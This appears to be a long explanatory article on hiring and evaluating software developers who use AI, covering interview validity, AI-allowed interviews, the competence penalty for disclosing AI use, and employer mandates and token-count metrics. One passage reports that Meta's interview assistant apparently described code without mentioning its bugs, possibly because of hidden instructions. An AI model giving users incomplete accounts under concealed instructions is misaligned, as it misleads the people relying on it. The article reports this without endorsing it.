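Giving every candidate the same task and scoring them on the same sheet makes an interview structured. In 2022, the psychologists Sackett, Zhang and colleagues revised the older research on hiring methods and found that structured interviews had the highest average predictive validity of the methods they compared. Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists their estimates as 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

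Suppose an employer interviews 100 people and hires the 10 with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the hires' scores will average about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean.) Multiplying 1.755 by the interview's validity gives the hires' expected job performance. For a structured interview, this is 0.42 × 1.755, or about 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant.

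| Method | Validity | Expected performance of the top 10% | Hires who turn out worse than the average applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.33 | 37% |

Someone 0.74 standard deviations above the average would outperform about 77% of applicants, and someone 0.33 above it would outperform about 63%. The structured interview more than doubles the improvement over hiring at random, but one hire in five is still worse than the average applicant.

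Validity also varies a lot between settings. For structured interviews, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.19. If they follow a bell curve, a structured interview is less valid than the average unstructured one in about one setting in nine, so using a scoring sheet doesn't guarantee a good interview.

The estimates are less certain for junior developers. They cover many occupations, and in about 80% of the studies behind such estimates, researchers tested people who already had the job. Sackett and colleagues couldn't tell whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced applicants. They also consider work samples generally unsuitable for entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after being hired.

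No one, including Canva, seems to have published a validity figure for interviews that allow AI. Employers can't assume the figure of 0.42 applies to these interviews, because candidates who bring different tools aren't really taking the same test, even if they answer the same questions.

An employer could estimate the validity of its interview by comparing scores with managers' ratings six months after hiring. But with a correlation of 0.3 among 40 hires, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0 to 0.56, so the interview could be useless or excellent. With 400 hires, the interval would be about 0.21 to 0.39. Few companies hire 400 developers with the same interview before they have to change it because of new AI models.

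### Using the team's own work as the test

Romaniuk's September 2026 study combines a survey about past interviews with a proposal for shorter ones that are closer to the job. The 911 respondents, 752 developers or candidates and 159 engineering managers, came from software groups on Reddit and LinkedIn. They remembered live interviews taking 1.3 hours in total in 2005–2010 and 5.5 hours in 2018–2022, with no change since. The number of rounds rose from 2.5 in 2005–2010 to 4.6 in 2023–2026.

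Respondents also rated how much interviews differed from real work, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.0 in 2005–2010 to 3.7 in 2018–2022, then fell to 3.1 in 2023–2026. AI-allowed interviews may have contributed to the recent drop, but the survey didn't record which formats had changed. Respondents chose to take part, Romaniuk didn't verify their jobs, and the data don't include their experience or country. The survey also didn't cover whether the people who passed these interviews were good at their jobs.

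Romaniuk rated 945 practice questions from public sources and judged that 80.5% tested knowledge often useful in ordinary software work. Apparently no second rater checked these ratings. If the ratings are right, interviews may have become burdensome because employers ask about too many relevant subjects for one job, rather than because the questions are useless.

The proposed Ticket-Based Pragmatic Assessment Framework is named after tickets, the descriptions teams write of work to be done. The employer holds at most two live sessions, totaling 80 to 120 minutes. The shorter one, 20 to 30 minutes, checks whether the candidate has the minimum knowledge and experience to start. In the longer one, the candidate explains how they would handle tickets like those the new employee will work on, then works out how an unfamiliar part of the project fits together.

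If the team uses AI, the candidate may use it too, and the employer provides the tool. The interviewer assesses whether the candidate gives the model the right context, notices errors and security problems, and adapts the output to the project.

Candidates have to meet a separate minimum standard for basic readiness, the tickets, and understanding the project. With a weighted average, high scores can make up for a low one. On the earlier scoring sheet, a candidate who accepted whatever the agent produced, and so got 1 for checking, would still score 3.8 overall with 5 for everything else. An employer that uses the sheet could require at least 3 for checking as well as a good total.

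Romaniuk describes the time limits as initial targets and proposes a field study to compare the framework with employers' existing interviews and track new hires for 90 and 180 days. Until someone runs such a study, the main evidence for the framework is older research on structured, job-related assessment.

### When the assistant does too much

AI-allowed interviews fail if the model can solve the task alone, as it did with Canva's old computer science questions. Employers can try each task on the strongest available model before using the task in an interview, and again whenever a better model comes out.

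Meta may have dealt with the problem by making the assistant less helpful. One senior candidate told King that Claude Sonnet worked brilliantly in Meta's practice environment but repeatedly failed at a simple maze problem in the interview. When another candidate asked the assistant to describe the code in the interview, its answer mentioned none of the bugs, though the same request exposed all of them in the candidate's own setup. Candidates suspect that hidden instructions stop the assistant from pointing out bugs or offering complete solutions, but this is only a theory, and some candidates noticed no difference.

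Weakening the assistant keeps the task difficult but makes the interview less like the job. Developers learn from experience which work they can safely leave to a particular model, and a weakened version penalises them for relying on that knowledge. An employer can instead test how well candidates check code by giving them a pull request and telling them it contains flaws, without altering the tool.

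Candidates can also learn the answers in advance. King reports an estimate that Meta has only about nine problems, several of which candidates have described online. Anyone who had read about the delivery fee to Sydney would find that mistake quickly. The employer would need to change the mistake from time to time, for example to a discount that fails to update when the customer removes an item.

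### Mistaking confidence for understanding

Interviewers often ask candidates to talk through their work, because otherwise they can't tell why someone accepted or changed the AI's code. Several people who took Meta's interview found keeping up this conversation harder than writing the code. Candidates who speak easily under pressure may therefore score higher than equally good developers who don't. Romaniuk acknowledges a similar risk in the ticket-based framework, which relies heavily on spoken explanations.

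A candidate can also explain code fluently and still miss a mistake in it. Wahome gives candidates sample AI output with a suggested comment to make to the interviewer. In one example, the code rejects usernames of fewer than eight characters, but its error message gives the minimum as three. The suggested comment covers the length check, the missing database connection and password security, but not this mismatch, so a candidate who repeated it would sound thorough while missing the error.

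The interviewer can guard against this by asking questions that have a right answer. "What does a customer pay after moving an order from Sydney to London?" is better than "Are you happy with the code?" because the interviewer can check the answer by running the program. The candidate should answer before running the program and without asking the AI.

### Candidates who can't afford to practise

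James Lowman, who leads an engineering team at the trade infrastructure company Starboard, used to ask candidates about the last three Claude Code skills (reusable sets of instructions for the agent) they had written. A college student applying for an internship answered "none", because they could afford only the free tools. LeadDev's *Your interview questions assume candidates can afford Claude Code Max* (2026) reports the case and quotes Matthew Sharp, who studies digital inequality at Oxford, warning that with such questions "you're also partly testing who can afford to practice in this way".

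Experienced developers face the cost too. James Rowe, an engineering manager who had recently been between jobs, had to show skill with agents in every interview and was spending $100 a month on the tools. In March 2026 GitHub removed its premium models from the student version of Copilot, and in June it capped students' monthly AI credits. Sharp points out that in the studies where AI helped less experienced workers the most, all participants had access to it, so these studies don't show what happens when some people can't pay.

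Employers can at least give candidates the same tool during the interview. Starboard replaced its take-home tests with a full-day trial on its own tools, although candidates who can't spare a day can still do a take-home exercise. Peter O'Connor of Stack Overflow has considered giving candidates access to the team's tools or paying for a month's subscription.

These measures don't make up for a year of practice, and many people lack the time as well as the money. O'Connor worries about losing excellent engineers who are single parents with full-time jobs. Meta's practice environment helps somewhat because everyone with an interview scheduled can use it, but candidates still need free evenings to practice.

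The scoring sheet can limit how much a candidate loses for lack of practice with the tool. If directing the tool has a weight of 15% and an unpracticed candidate scores two points lower there, the total falls by only 0.3 points. The real loss may be larger, because a candidate who struggles with the tool has less time to check its work. LeadDev describes individual cases, so it isn't clear how many good developers employers reject for lack of practice.

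### Hiring for "hunger" and a simulated customer

Some employers look for personal qualities instead of testing skill with AI tools. Rieseberg, whose Anthropic team dropped coding interviews, has seen relatively new engineers overtake more experienced people who were probably better coders, and sums this up as "hunger beats tenure". The resulting advice is to choose one ambitious idea that would help the business and build a working prototype over a weekend.

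Laurie Voss, who writes the Seldo blog, objects to "hunger" as a hiring criterion in *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026). Voss argues that the word sounds like code for youth, which employers may not legally hire for, and that youth wouldn't help them choose between junior candidates anyway, because most are about the same age.

Rieseberg's advice is meant for engineers who lack status and influence, which could include a 50-year-old who has just changed careers. But an interviewer who wants to see hunger may treat weekend projects as evidence of it, and people with children have fewer free weekends. The recruiters in Stephany and colleagues' experiment preferred younger engineers, and a vague criterion like hunger makes it easier for an interviewer to act on that preference without noticing.

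Voss would test more specific abilities. One is product sense, the ability to work out what problem the customer really has, including constraints the customer doesn't mention. In the proposed interview, one language model plays a customer and the candidate uses another to build the software. The employer sees which candidates work out what to build. The interview would take a few hours, whereas Shopify and Cloudflare use internships lasting months, which Voss thinks start-ups can't afford.

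For the delivery-fee task, the simulated customer might be a shop owner who complains only that people are paying twice. The employer could give the model five other facts to reveal when asked, such as the price of delivery to Sydney and a voucher for free delivery within London. The interviewer could then count how many of the five the finished program handles correctly. This would be easier to score consistently than Canva's airport task, because the employer would know in advance which facts the candidate had to find out.

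But the model might give a fact to one candidate and not to another who asked in different words. The employer would have to read the transcripts and allow for this. Candidates could also use the model they are building with to generate questions for the customer. It would be odd to forbid this, since a developer could do the same at work, but the answers they got from the customer would then be weaker evidence of their own product sense.

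## Judging colleagues who use AI

After a developer is hired, colleagues and managers judge their work, often knowing less than an interviewer would about how they use AI. An interviewer can watch a candidate direct an agent, but a colleague reviewing a pull request mostly sees finished code, sometimes with a note that AI helped write it. A competence penalty occurs when that note lowers the colleague's opinion of the author's ability, even though the work is the same. Researchers found a clear penalty at one Chinese technology company and none at Microsoft.

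### The same code with and without AI

A Chinese company had put an AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer and promoted it heavily. Internal tests suggested that it raised productivity by up to 30%. Yet after a year, only 41% of the company's 28,698 software engineers had used it even once, according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025). The share was 43% among men and 31% among women, and it was a few percentage points lower among engineers aged 32 or over than among younger ones. Among engineers who used the assistant, the median woman copied 15 lines of its code and the median man 34.

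Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, tested whether using AI made engineers look less able. They asked 1,026 engineers, half of them women, to rate the same short piece of Python code and the engineer who had supposedly written it. They randomly varied whether that engineer was described as a man or a woman, and as having used AI or not.

On an 11-point scale, the average rating of the code author's competence fell from 6.80 without AI to 6.18 with it, a drop of about 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations. The code itself averaged 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) mistakenly reports that engineers rated the code 9% worse, when the 9% drop was in their ratings of the author's competence.

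The penalty was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. The group averages below follow from the published totals if the four groups were equal in size.

| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 |
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 |

A man who had used AI therefore got about the same rating as a woman who had not.

Men's ratings probably fell too, although Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, says in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that a man's rating "remains the same". With about 256 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the men's drop runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.75 points. LeadDev's percentages, 6% for men and 13% for women, also match the table.

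By the same calculation, the difference between men and women is less certain than most reports imply. If the true penalty were equal, a gap of 0.42 points between the two drops would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Some evidence from outside the software industry supports the difference. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which people read identical AI-written CVs from "Emily" and "James" and were twice as likely to doubt Emily's competence.

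Acar and colleagues also say the penalty was more severe for older workers. But the author's age didn't vary in the design Çıtak describes, so the evidence on age seems to be about how much engineers used the tool and what they expected to happen from using it.

Those expectations come from a separate survey of 919 engineers, who rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding if they used AI. Among those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had used the assistant, compared with 33% of those who answered above 4. Women and older engineers expected slightly more of a penalty than men and younger ones, but the average was below 2 in all four groups. Most engineers weren't worried, so fear of a penalty can explain only part of why so few used the assistant. Some may have found it unhelpful.

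### Why the author loses credit

Gai and colleagues argue that using a tool for a task suggests that the person couldn't do it alone. A reviewer can judge the code by reading it, but can't tell how much of it is the author's work. This would explain why reviewers rated the author lower but not the code.

The inference doesn't require any prejudice. Suppose half of a company's developers are strong and half are weak. A reviewer reads a good pull request and wants to know how likely it is that the author is strong. The answer depends on what the reviewer believes AI can do for a weak developer:

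| What the reviewer believes | Strong developers who would submit good code | Weak developers who would | Chance that the author is strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The author worked without AI | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| AI helped, but the author had to catch its mistakes | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| AI did nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 51% |

In the last row, the reviewer has learned almost nothing about the author. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, defended the penalty similarly to LeadDev, saying an engineer who uses AI is more likely not to fully understand the code.

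People who use AI also feel that the work is less their own. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 programming students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own on average, compared with 81% for 26 students who worked without it. The reviewers at the Chinese company gave slightly less credit, attributing 40% of the work to the AI-assisted man and 35% to the woman.

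Dividing the credit can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers controlled for how much of the work reviewers attributed to each author, women still got lower competence ratings than men.

### Laziness and lower pay

People judge AI users harshly in other kinds of office work too. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) covers employees in general rather than developers. According to PsyPost, Reif took up the subject after employees at several organisations said they hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, not because of the quality of its output.

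Their poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024) reports that employees expected others to see them as lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI, and that other people did see AI users that way. In a hiring task where participants had a financial reason to choose well, those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business at the researchers' university, reports that people judged AI users more harshly than employees who had asked a colleague for help or used other software, so the objection wasn't to getting help as such.

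*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 experiments, with 3,846 people, on whether such judgements affect pay. None was about developers, and the "managers" were participants playing that role.

In the first experiment, 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer to make an advert. Those who read nothing about AI offered $47 on average, while those who read that the designer would use it offered $33, a very large effect of 1.23 standard deviations. Both groups read that the advert would take about an hour, so unless participants doubted that estimate, they weren't offering less just because they expected a shorter job.

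Kim and colleagues then used real money. They had people write short posts promoting a coffee maker, and picked four of similar length and quality. Another 140 people divided a $1 bonus among the four writers, with two of the posts labelled at random as AI-assisted. The two writers with the AI label got 35 cents between them and the other two got 65. Seeing the labels side by side may have encouraged people to base their decisions on them. But the gap remained when 505 new participants each saw a single post and chose a bonus of up to $5. They gave $2.28 on average with the label and $3.27 without it.

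The belief that people who use AI deserve less credit accounts for a good part of these cuts. In a repeat of the graphic-design experiment, the offer fell by $11, and about $6 of that was statistically linked to this belief. Participants were asked about credit after they set the pay, so the result can't prove which came first. They may have been justifying an offer they had already made.

The loss of credit reduced a web designer's bonus by about $27 when the bonus was customary, but by only about $17 when the employment contract specified it. Developers with a fixed salary may therefore have less to lose than freelancers, although managers still have discretion over bonuses and promotions.

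### Whether the penalty fades as people use AI

If reviewers penalise AI use because they overestimate what AI does, reviewers who use it themselves should be more lenient, since they know how often it goes wrong and how much checking it needs. At the Chinese company, reviewers who had never used the assistant rated an author's competence 0.90 points lower for using AI, while the ratings from those who had used it barely changed. Men who hadn't used the assistant were the harshest on women, whom they rated 1.79 points lower. The size of that last difference is uncertain because the groups compared probably had fewer than 100 people each.

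Engineers who already thought AI was for weak programmers would have avoided the assistant, so this pattern doesn't prove that using AI makes people more lenient toward colleagues who use it. A better test is a workplace where nearly everyone uses AI, including people who might have preferred not to.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran that test at Microsoft in October and November 2025 (*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, 2026). Each of 447 full-time software engineers, 98% of whom used AI at least occasionally to write code, reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was a Level 1 engineer or a much more senior Principal engineer, and whether a sentence in the description said that AI had helped or that no AI had been used.

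The AI label lowered competence ratings by 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.13 to a gain of 0.06. Butler and colleagues calculate that a penalty like the one at the Chinese company would have lowered them by about 0.28. The label also did not detectably change ratings of the code or whether reviewers would recommend the author for a job.

The result rules out a penalty as large as the earlier one, but not one nearly half that size. Some reviewers may also have missed the sentence about AI, since the researchers didn't check. If only half noticed it, the penalty among them could be as large as 0.26. The sentence also described AI as assisting a human author, and reviewers might react differently to a pull request written entirely by an agent. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment from before modern language models in which engineers rejected code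 changes more often when the label gave a machine as the author.

Other evidence suggests that experience with AI reduces the penalty but does not always remove it. eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* reports that in Reif and colleagues' experiments, the penalty shrank when the manager used AI or when AI suited the task. Butler and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted workers less for disclosing AI use, even for proofreading. This loss of trust was smaller among evaluators who viewed technology favourably, but it did not disappear.

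In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who had themselves been judged on their AI use still ranked others lower for relying on AI more. Each worker ranked 20 people, knowing how accurate each had been and how much each had relied on AI, and had a financial incentive to predict who would do well in a later job. These workers may have accepted some AI use as normal but seen heavy reliance as a bad sign. The Microsoft experiment could not have shown this difference because it only compared some AI use with none.

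Experiments from 2026 still found the penalty. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, had 961 American office workers judge a colleague by an email summarising a business proposal. When a note disclosed AI use, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", which is hard to interpret without the underlying ratings. It could mean, for example, that 2% thought the colleague lazy without the note and 20% with it, which would still be a minority.

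In workplaces that celebrated AI, the difference in perceived laziness almost vanished, and participants rated AI users as more efficient. This fits the Microsoft result, but participants described their own team's attitude, and people who choose such teams may already have been more favourable to AI.

*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a study by Samuel Meyers and others in which supervisors were harsher. They had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without considering its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. Knowing whether an employee had used AI may have influenced them more than it would someone who could read the work, because they had little else to go on.

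Nobody seems to have repeated the same experiment at the same company a few years apart. The difference in results between the Chinese company and Microsoft could come from how common AI use was, but the studies also differed in country, in how the researchers disclosed AI use, and in whether reviewers knew the author's gender. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may be unusually comfortable with them.

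### Why AI can help a CV and hurt a code review

In the CV experiment by Stephany and colleagues, recruiters preferred software engineers who listed AI skills. An engineer who benefits from listing those skills could still lose coworkers' respect by using AI on a pull request.

These reactions are consistent because the two statements are about different things. "I can debug with an AI assistant" adds a skill to the CV, and the recruiter has no finished work to divide between the person and the tool. "An AI assistant helped me debug this" describes finished work, which the reviewer then treats as weaker evidence of the author's ability. Emily's and James's CVs were also finished work, and because AI had written them, readers started to wonder what the candidates could do themselves.

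Recruiters and colleagues also have different interests. A recruiter wants someone who will get a lot done, while a colleague may be competing with that person for a promotion. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that employees gave less help to colleagues who worked with AI. Some people will even give up their own money to punish AI users, according to *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026). But rivalry can't be the main reason AI use is judged differently on a CV than in a code review. In Reif and colleagues' hiring task, participants were choosing workers, and those who didn't use AI still avoided workers who did.

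An evaluator's own use of AI seems to matter more than their role. Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly were the most likely to favour AI skills, and engineers who had used the assistant didn't mark others down for using it. A developer could do well with a recruiter who uses AI every day, then join a team that doesn't and be marked down for using it.

The studies' timing explains less of the difference in their results. The figures on who used the Chinese company's assistant are from 2024, and agents were much more capable by the time of the CV experiment in August and September 2025. But the Microsoft experiment began only a month later and found no penalty for using AI, while Atlassian found a large one the following spring.

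### What a reviewer or manager can do

One option is to hide who wrote the code, which should help most with judgements based on gender or rank. Butler and colleagues cite a study of GitHub in which project maintainers accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when they couldn't see the author's gender, and less often when they could. In their own experiment, when the same code was attributed to a Level 1 engineer instead of a Principal, ratings were 0.18 standard deviations lower for the author's competence and 0.15 lower for the code.

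Hiding names is less practical in a team of six, where everyone knows who has been working on delivery fees. Hiding them also makes it harder to ask the author a question, and it leaves the AI label in place, so a reviewer might still think less of the unnamed author and remember that opinion when the name comes out.

A manager could remove the AI label instead, as the Chinese study suggests. This would take some effort, because Claude Code and other agents now add a line naming themselves as co-authors by default. It would also deprive reviewers of a useful warning. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on developers' online comments to theorise that scepticism towards AI code makes reviewers look more deeply and find more problems, but slows their reviews. A reviewer who knows that an agent fixed the double delivery charge has an extra reason to test an order to Sydney.

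Real AI-written code can also differ from human-written code. In field data reported by LeadDev, AI-generated changes received 1.92 times as many review threads that blocked approval as human-written changes, and 1.39 times as many comments. The AI code used nearly twice as many loops and made fewer calls to standard libraries. Reviewers may have been biased against it, but they also had more to object to. The experiments with identical code can't measure how much extra scrutiny real AI code deserves.

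If managers scored the work before seeing the AI label, reviewers could still use the label as a warning, but it would have less effect on performance ratings. Nobody appears to have tested this order directly. The label had little effect on ratings of the code at either company, which suggests that engineers can judge the work fairly. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments with real bonuses, people paid less for AI-assisted posts even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Managers would therefore also need to decide in advance how the score affects pay. The cut was smaller when a contract fixed the bonus, which suggests that this would help, though not completely.

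Employers could also require everyone to disclose AI use. Suppose 90 developers in a team of 100 use AI and half of them admit it. Reviewers see 45 people labeled as AI users and 55 without the label, although 45 of those 55 also used AI. Only the developers who admit it risk a penalty. If everyone has to disclose, 90 people have the label, and reviewers learn little from it about any one of them.

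At the Chinese company, where 41% had tried the assistant, the same rule would have singled out a minority. Gai told HR Reporter that people who fear being judged might avoid AI or lie about using it, and advised against forcing them to disclose. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian research organisation, disagreed and thought openness was important, at least until AI use is so common that nobody needs to mention it. Disclosure is easier where people already expect it. The Microsoft engineers rated their comfort with others knowing they used AI to write code at 6.17 out of 7 on average. Employers that count AI use in performance reviews give people a different reason to misreport it.

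A manager who wants to judge a developer's ability can ask about the code. For example, a reviewer who believes AI did nearly all the work on a good pull request might give its author a 51% chance of being a strong developer. The reviewer then asks the author to say, without using AI, what a customer pays after redirecting an order to Sydney. If 90% of strong developers and 30% of weak ones would get it right, a correct answer raises the chance to 76%, close to the 80% the reviewer would give an author who had written the code alone.

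## Requiring, rewarding or restricting AI tools at work

Some employers have an AI mandate, a rule that staff must use AI, while others restrict or forbid the tools. The two groups have moved closer together. During 2026 several companies stopped rewarding heavy AI use, and some that had banned AI in 2023 now supply it themselves.

### How a mandate works

Employers usually begin by paying for a coding assistant and training people to use it. They may then set a deadline or a usage target, count AI use in performance reviews, and finally dismiss people who don't comply. Employers add this pressure because many people never try a tool just because it is available. For example, most engineers at the Chinese company that Acar and colleagues studied had not tried its assistant after a year. A developer's first tasks with a new tool can also take longer than usual, so someone who would benefit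 after a month of practice may keep putting off using it.

After Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, bought licences for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, heard that getting engineers started might take several quarters. He instead told every engineer to set up the tools by the end of the week. They didn't have to use them daily until they had some training, but those who missed the deadline had to explain why at a Saturday meeting. Some had just come back from a trip, but others had no good reason "and they got fired", Armstrong said on a podcast in August 2025, according to *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

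Armstrong didn't say how many engineers lost their jobs, and Coinbase did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment. The engineers may have objected to AI or just ignored a message. Armstrong also said AI was writing about a third of the company's code, but Coinbase had just given everyone the tools, so that share doesn't show that the firings made a difference.

In May 2026 Coinbase cut 14% of its staff, just under 700 people. *Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Armstrong blamed a downturn in cryptocurrency for part of the cut, but mainly wanted fewer layers of management and smaller teams, some of which might be one person directing agents. Unlike the earlier firings, these layoffs didn't penalize people for missing a deadline to adopt AI. AI may also be a convenient explanation for layoffs. Aleksandar Tomic, an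 associate dean at Boston College, told Fortune that investors dislike hearing about business problems but reward companies that cut staff for efficiency.

Puri (2026) reports in *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI* that IgniteTech, a business software company, replaced about 80% of its staff over two years after workers resisted AI. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, told Fortune in 2025 that employees had to spend every Monday on AI projects and that technical staff resisted most. Vaughan says he would do it again, and the company says productivity rose. But IgniteTech changed its tools and most of its staff over the same period, so it is unclear which change helped. The 80% may also include people who left for other reasons.

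### Employers that count AI use

Several large employers have made AI use part of how they judge staff, though they count different things:

| Employer | What it counted or required | Later change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Token use and AI-assisted coding, among hundreds of tracked measures | Dropped token counts from reviews in September 2026 |
| Salesforce | Spending of at least $170 a month on Claude Code and Cursor | Removed the upper limit for some teams in spring 2026 |
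| Amazon | Token use and adoption of AI tools | Revised its guidance in October 2026 |
| Accenture | AI use as a factor in promotion | None reported |
| An internet company in Shenzhen | AI must write more than 80% of a programmer's code | None reported |

The last two cases come from Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) ("AI use enters performance reviews"), an article on a Chinese business site. It also lists Alibaba and Meituan as companies that include AI measures in staff targets or reviews. Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's AI models, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 exchanges with AI a day could resign.

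At the Shenzhen company, programmers sent screenshots to the people who ran the tracking system, complaining that it had counted their AI-written code as handwritten. At other companies, staff passed off plans they had written themselves as AI output to get them approved. People have a reason to hide AI use because of the competence penalty and to invent it when they have a quota to meet, so employers lose reliable information about how their developers work.

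### What happens when employers count tokens

A token is a small piece of text, about three quarters of a word on average, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A token count covers both what the model reads and what it writes. AI companies charge business customers by the token, so employers already have these counts and can easily turn them into a measure of each person's AI use.

Ranking developers by token use can reward waste and penalize efficiency. Suppose a finished feature takes about 10 million tokens. A developer who finishes five features in a quarter uses 50 million, and one who finishes two uses 20 million, so the count ranks them correctly. Once tokens matter in reviews, the second developer can overtake the first by having an agent use another 40 million tokens on prototypes nobody needs. A third developer, who gives the agent precise instructions, might finish five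 features with 25 million tokens and appear half as productive as the first.

People in the industry call inflating one's AI use "tokenmaxxing". In spring 2026, a Microsoft engineer who worried about seeming to use too little AI told Orosz, in *The Pulse*, about asking it questions that the documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long. The engineer also had it prototype features only to throw them away, and used the agent for work that would have been much faster by hand. At Salesforce, where anyone can look up a colleague's AI spending, many developers aim to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising. Aiming for 5% above the previous month's average would raise spending by about 80% in a year.

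Meta's best-known token count was an unofficial leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", built by an employee. It ranked the top 250 users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis (2026). Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. That is far more text than anyone could read or write, because an AI agent rereads files and its own earlier steps as it works.

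Orosz estimates that these tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or perhaps a little over $100 million with a large customer's discount. The higher figure implies $15 per million tokens, which is probably too high, since providers charge far less for text the model has already processed. Even $100 million comes to nearly $1,200 per employee a month. If an employee costs $20,000 a month, AI would have to make them 6% more productive to pay for itself. Meta took the leaderboard down a day after the press reported the numbers.

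These accounts come mostly from a few anonymous engineers, so they show how people inflate the count but not how common it is. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this at a medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The mandate got many people to try the assistant for the first time, but employees' monthly totals clustered at exactly 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

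The company then halved the target to 100, at different times in different branches. Gong and colleagues used the staggered dates to separate the effect of the lower target from other changes. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The small drop in useful queries could be due to chance.

Sales employees also sold 7% more after the change. Saved time probably can't explain the whole increase, because a person who sent 60 fewer queries a month, at two minutes each, would gain two hours, little more than 1% of their working time. Perhaps the padding also distracted people from their other work, or the 7% estimate is too high. The study compares a high target with a lower one, so it doesn't show what would happen without a mandate, and developers may respond differently from sales staff.

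Shopify has tried to track AI spending without rewarding it. It renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard". When someone's spending jumps within a day, it cuts off their access until they confirm that the jump was deliberate. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are building. He told Orosz that these checks have caught agents running out of control and revealed bugs in Shopify's own systems. But they haven't stopped careless use. In September 2026 the chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

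### Amazon and Meta revise their rules

Amazon staff reportedly ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard that the company dropped in May 2026. On 27 October, Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use, adoption of AI tools and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures that could raise costs and make software more complicated if used as targets. Terkowitz asks engineers to focus instead on long-term results for customers, the business and their teams.

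Under the guidance, if an engineer's work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should write down why and tell colleagues and the manager. For example, an engineer might report that an agent kept breaking an old payment system because the system's tests covered so little.

But Amazon hasn't abandoned AI or the measures. Terkowitz expects AI to be at the centre of software engineering and tells anyone not yet using it to start as soon as possible. According to the memo, token use and similar figures correlate well with results. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) points out that Amazon gave no numbers for the gains of its keenest teams. Even if the correlation is real, productive engineers may use more tokens because they do more work.

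*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) recommends that managers look at staff around the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use, asking the lightest users what is in the way and checking whether the heaviest produce correspondingly more. This is more useful than a ranking, but somebody is always near the bottom, however much the whole team uses AI, so engineers who want to avoid that conversation still have a reason to use a few more tokens than they need.

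In November 2025, Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would become a "core expectation", according to a press report quoted by Parekh in *Meta steps back from AI 'tokenmaxxing'*. In September 2026, it told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact", Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* ("Meta removes the token counter from reviews"). A spokesperson called this a clarification and said Meta had always judged people by their contributions. Some employees disagree. They had reason to think token use mattered, because Meta had been tracking it in its performance system.

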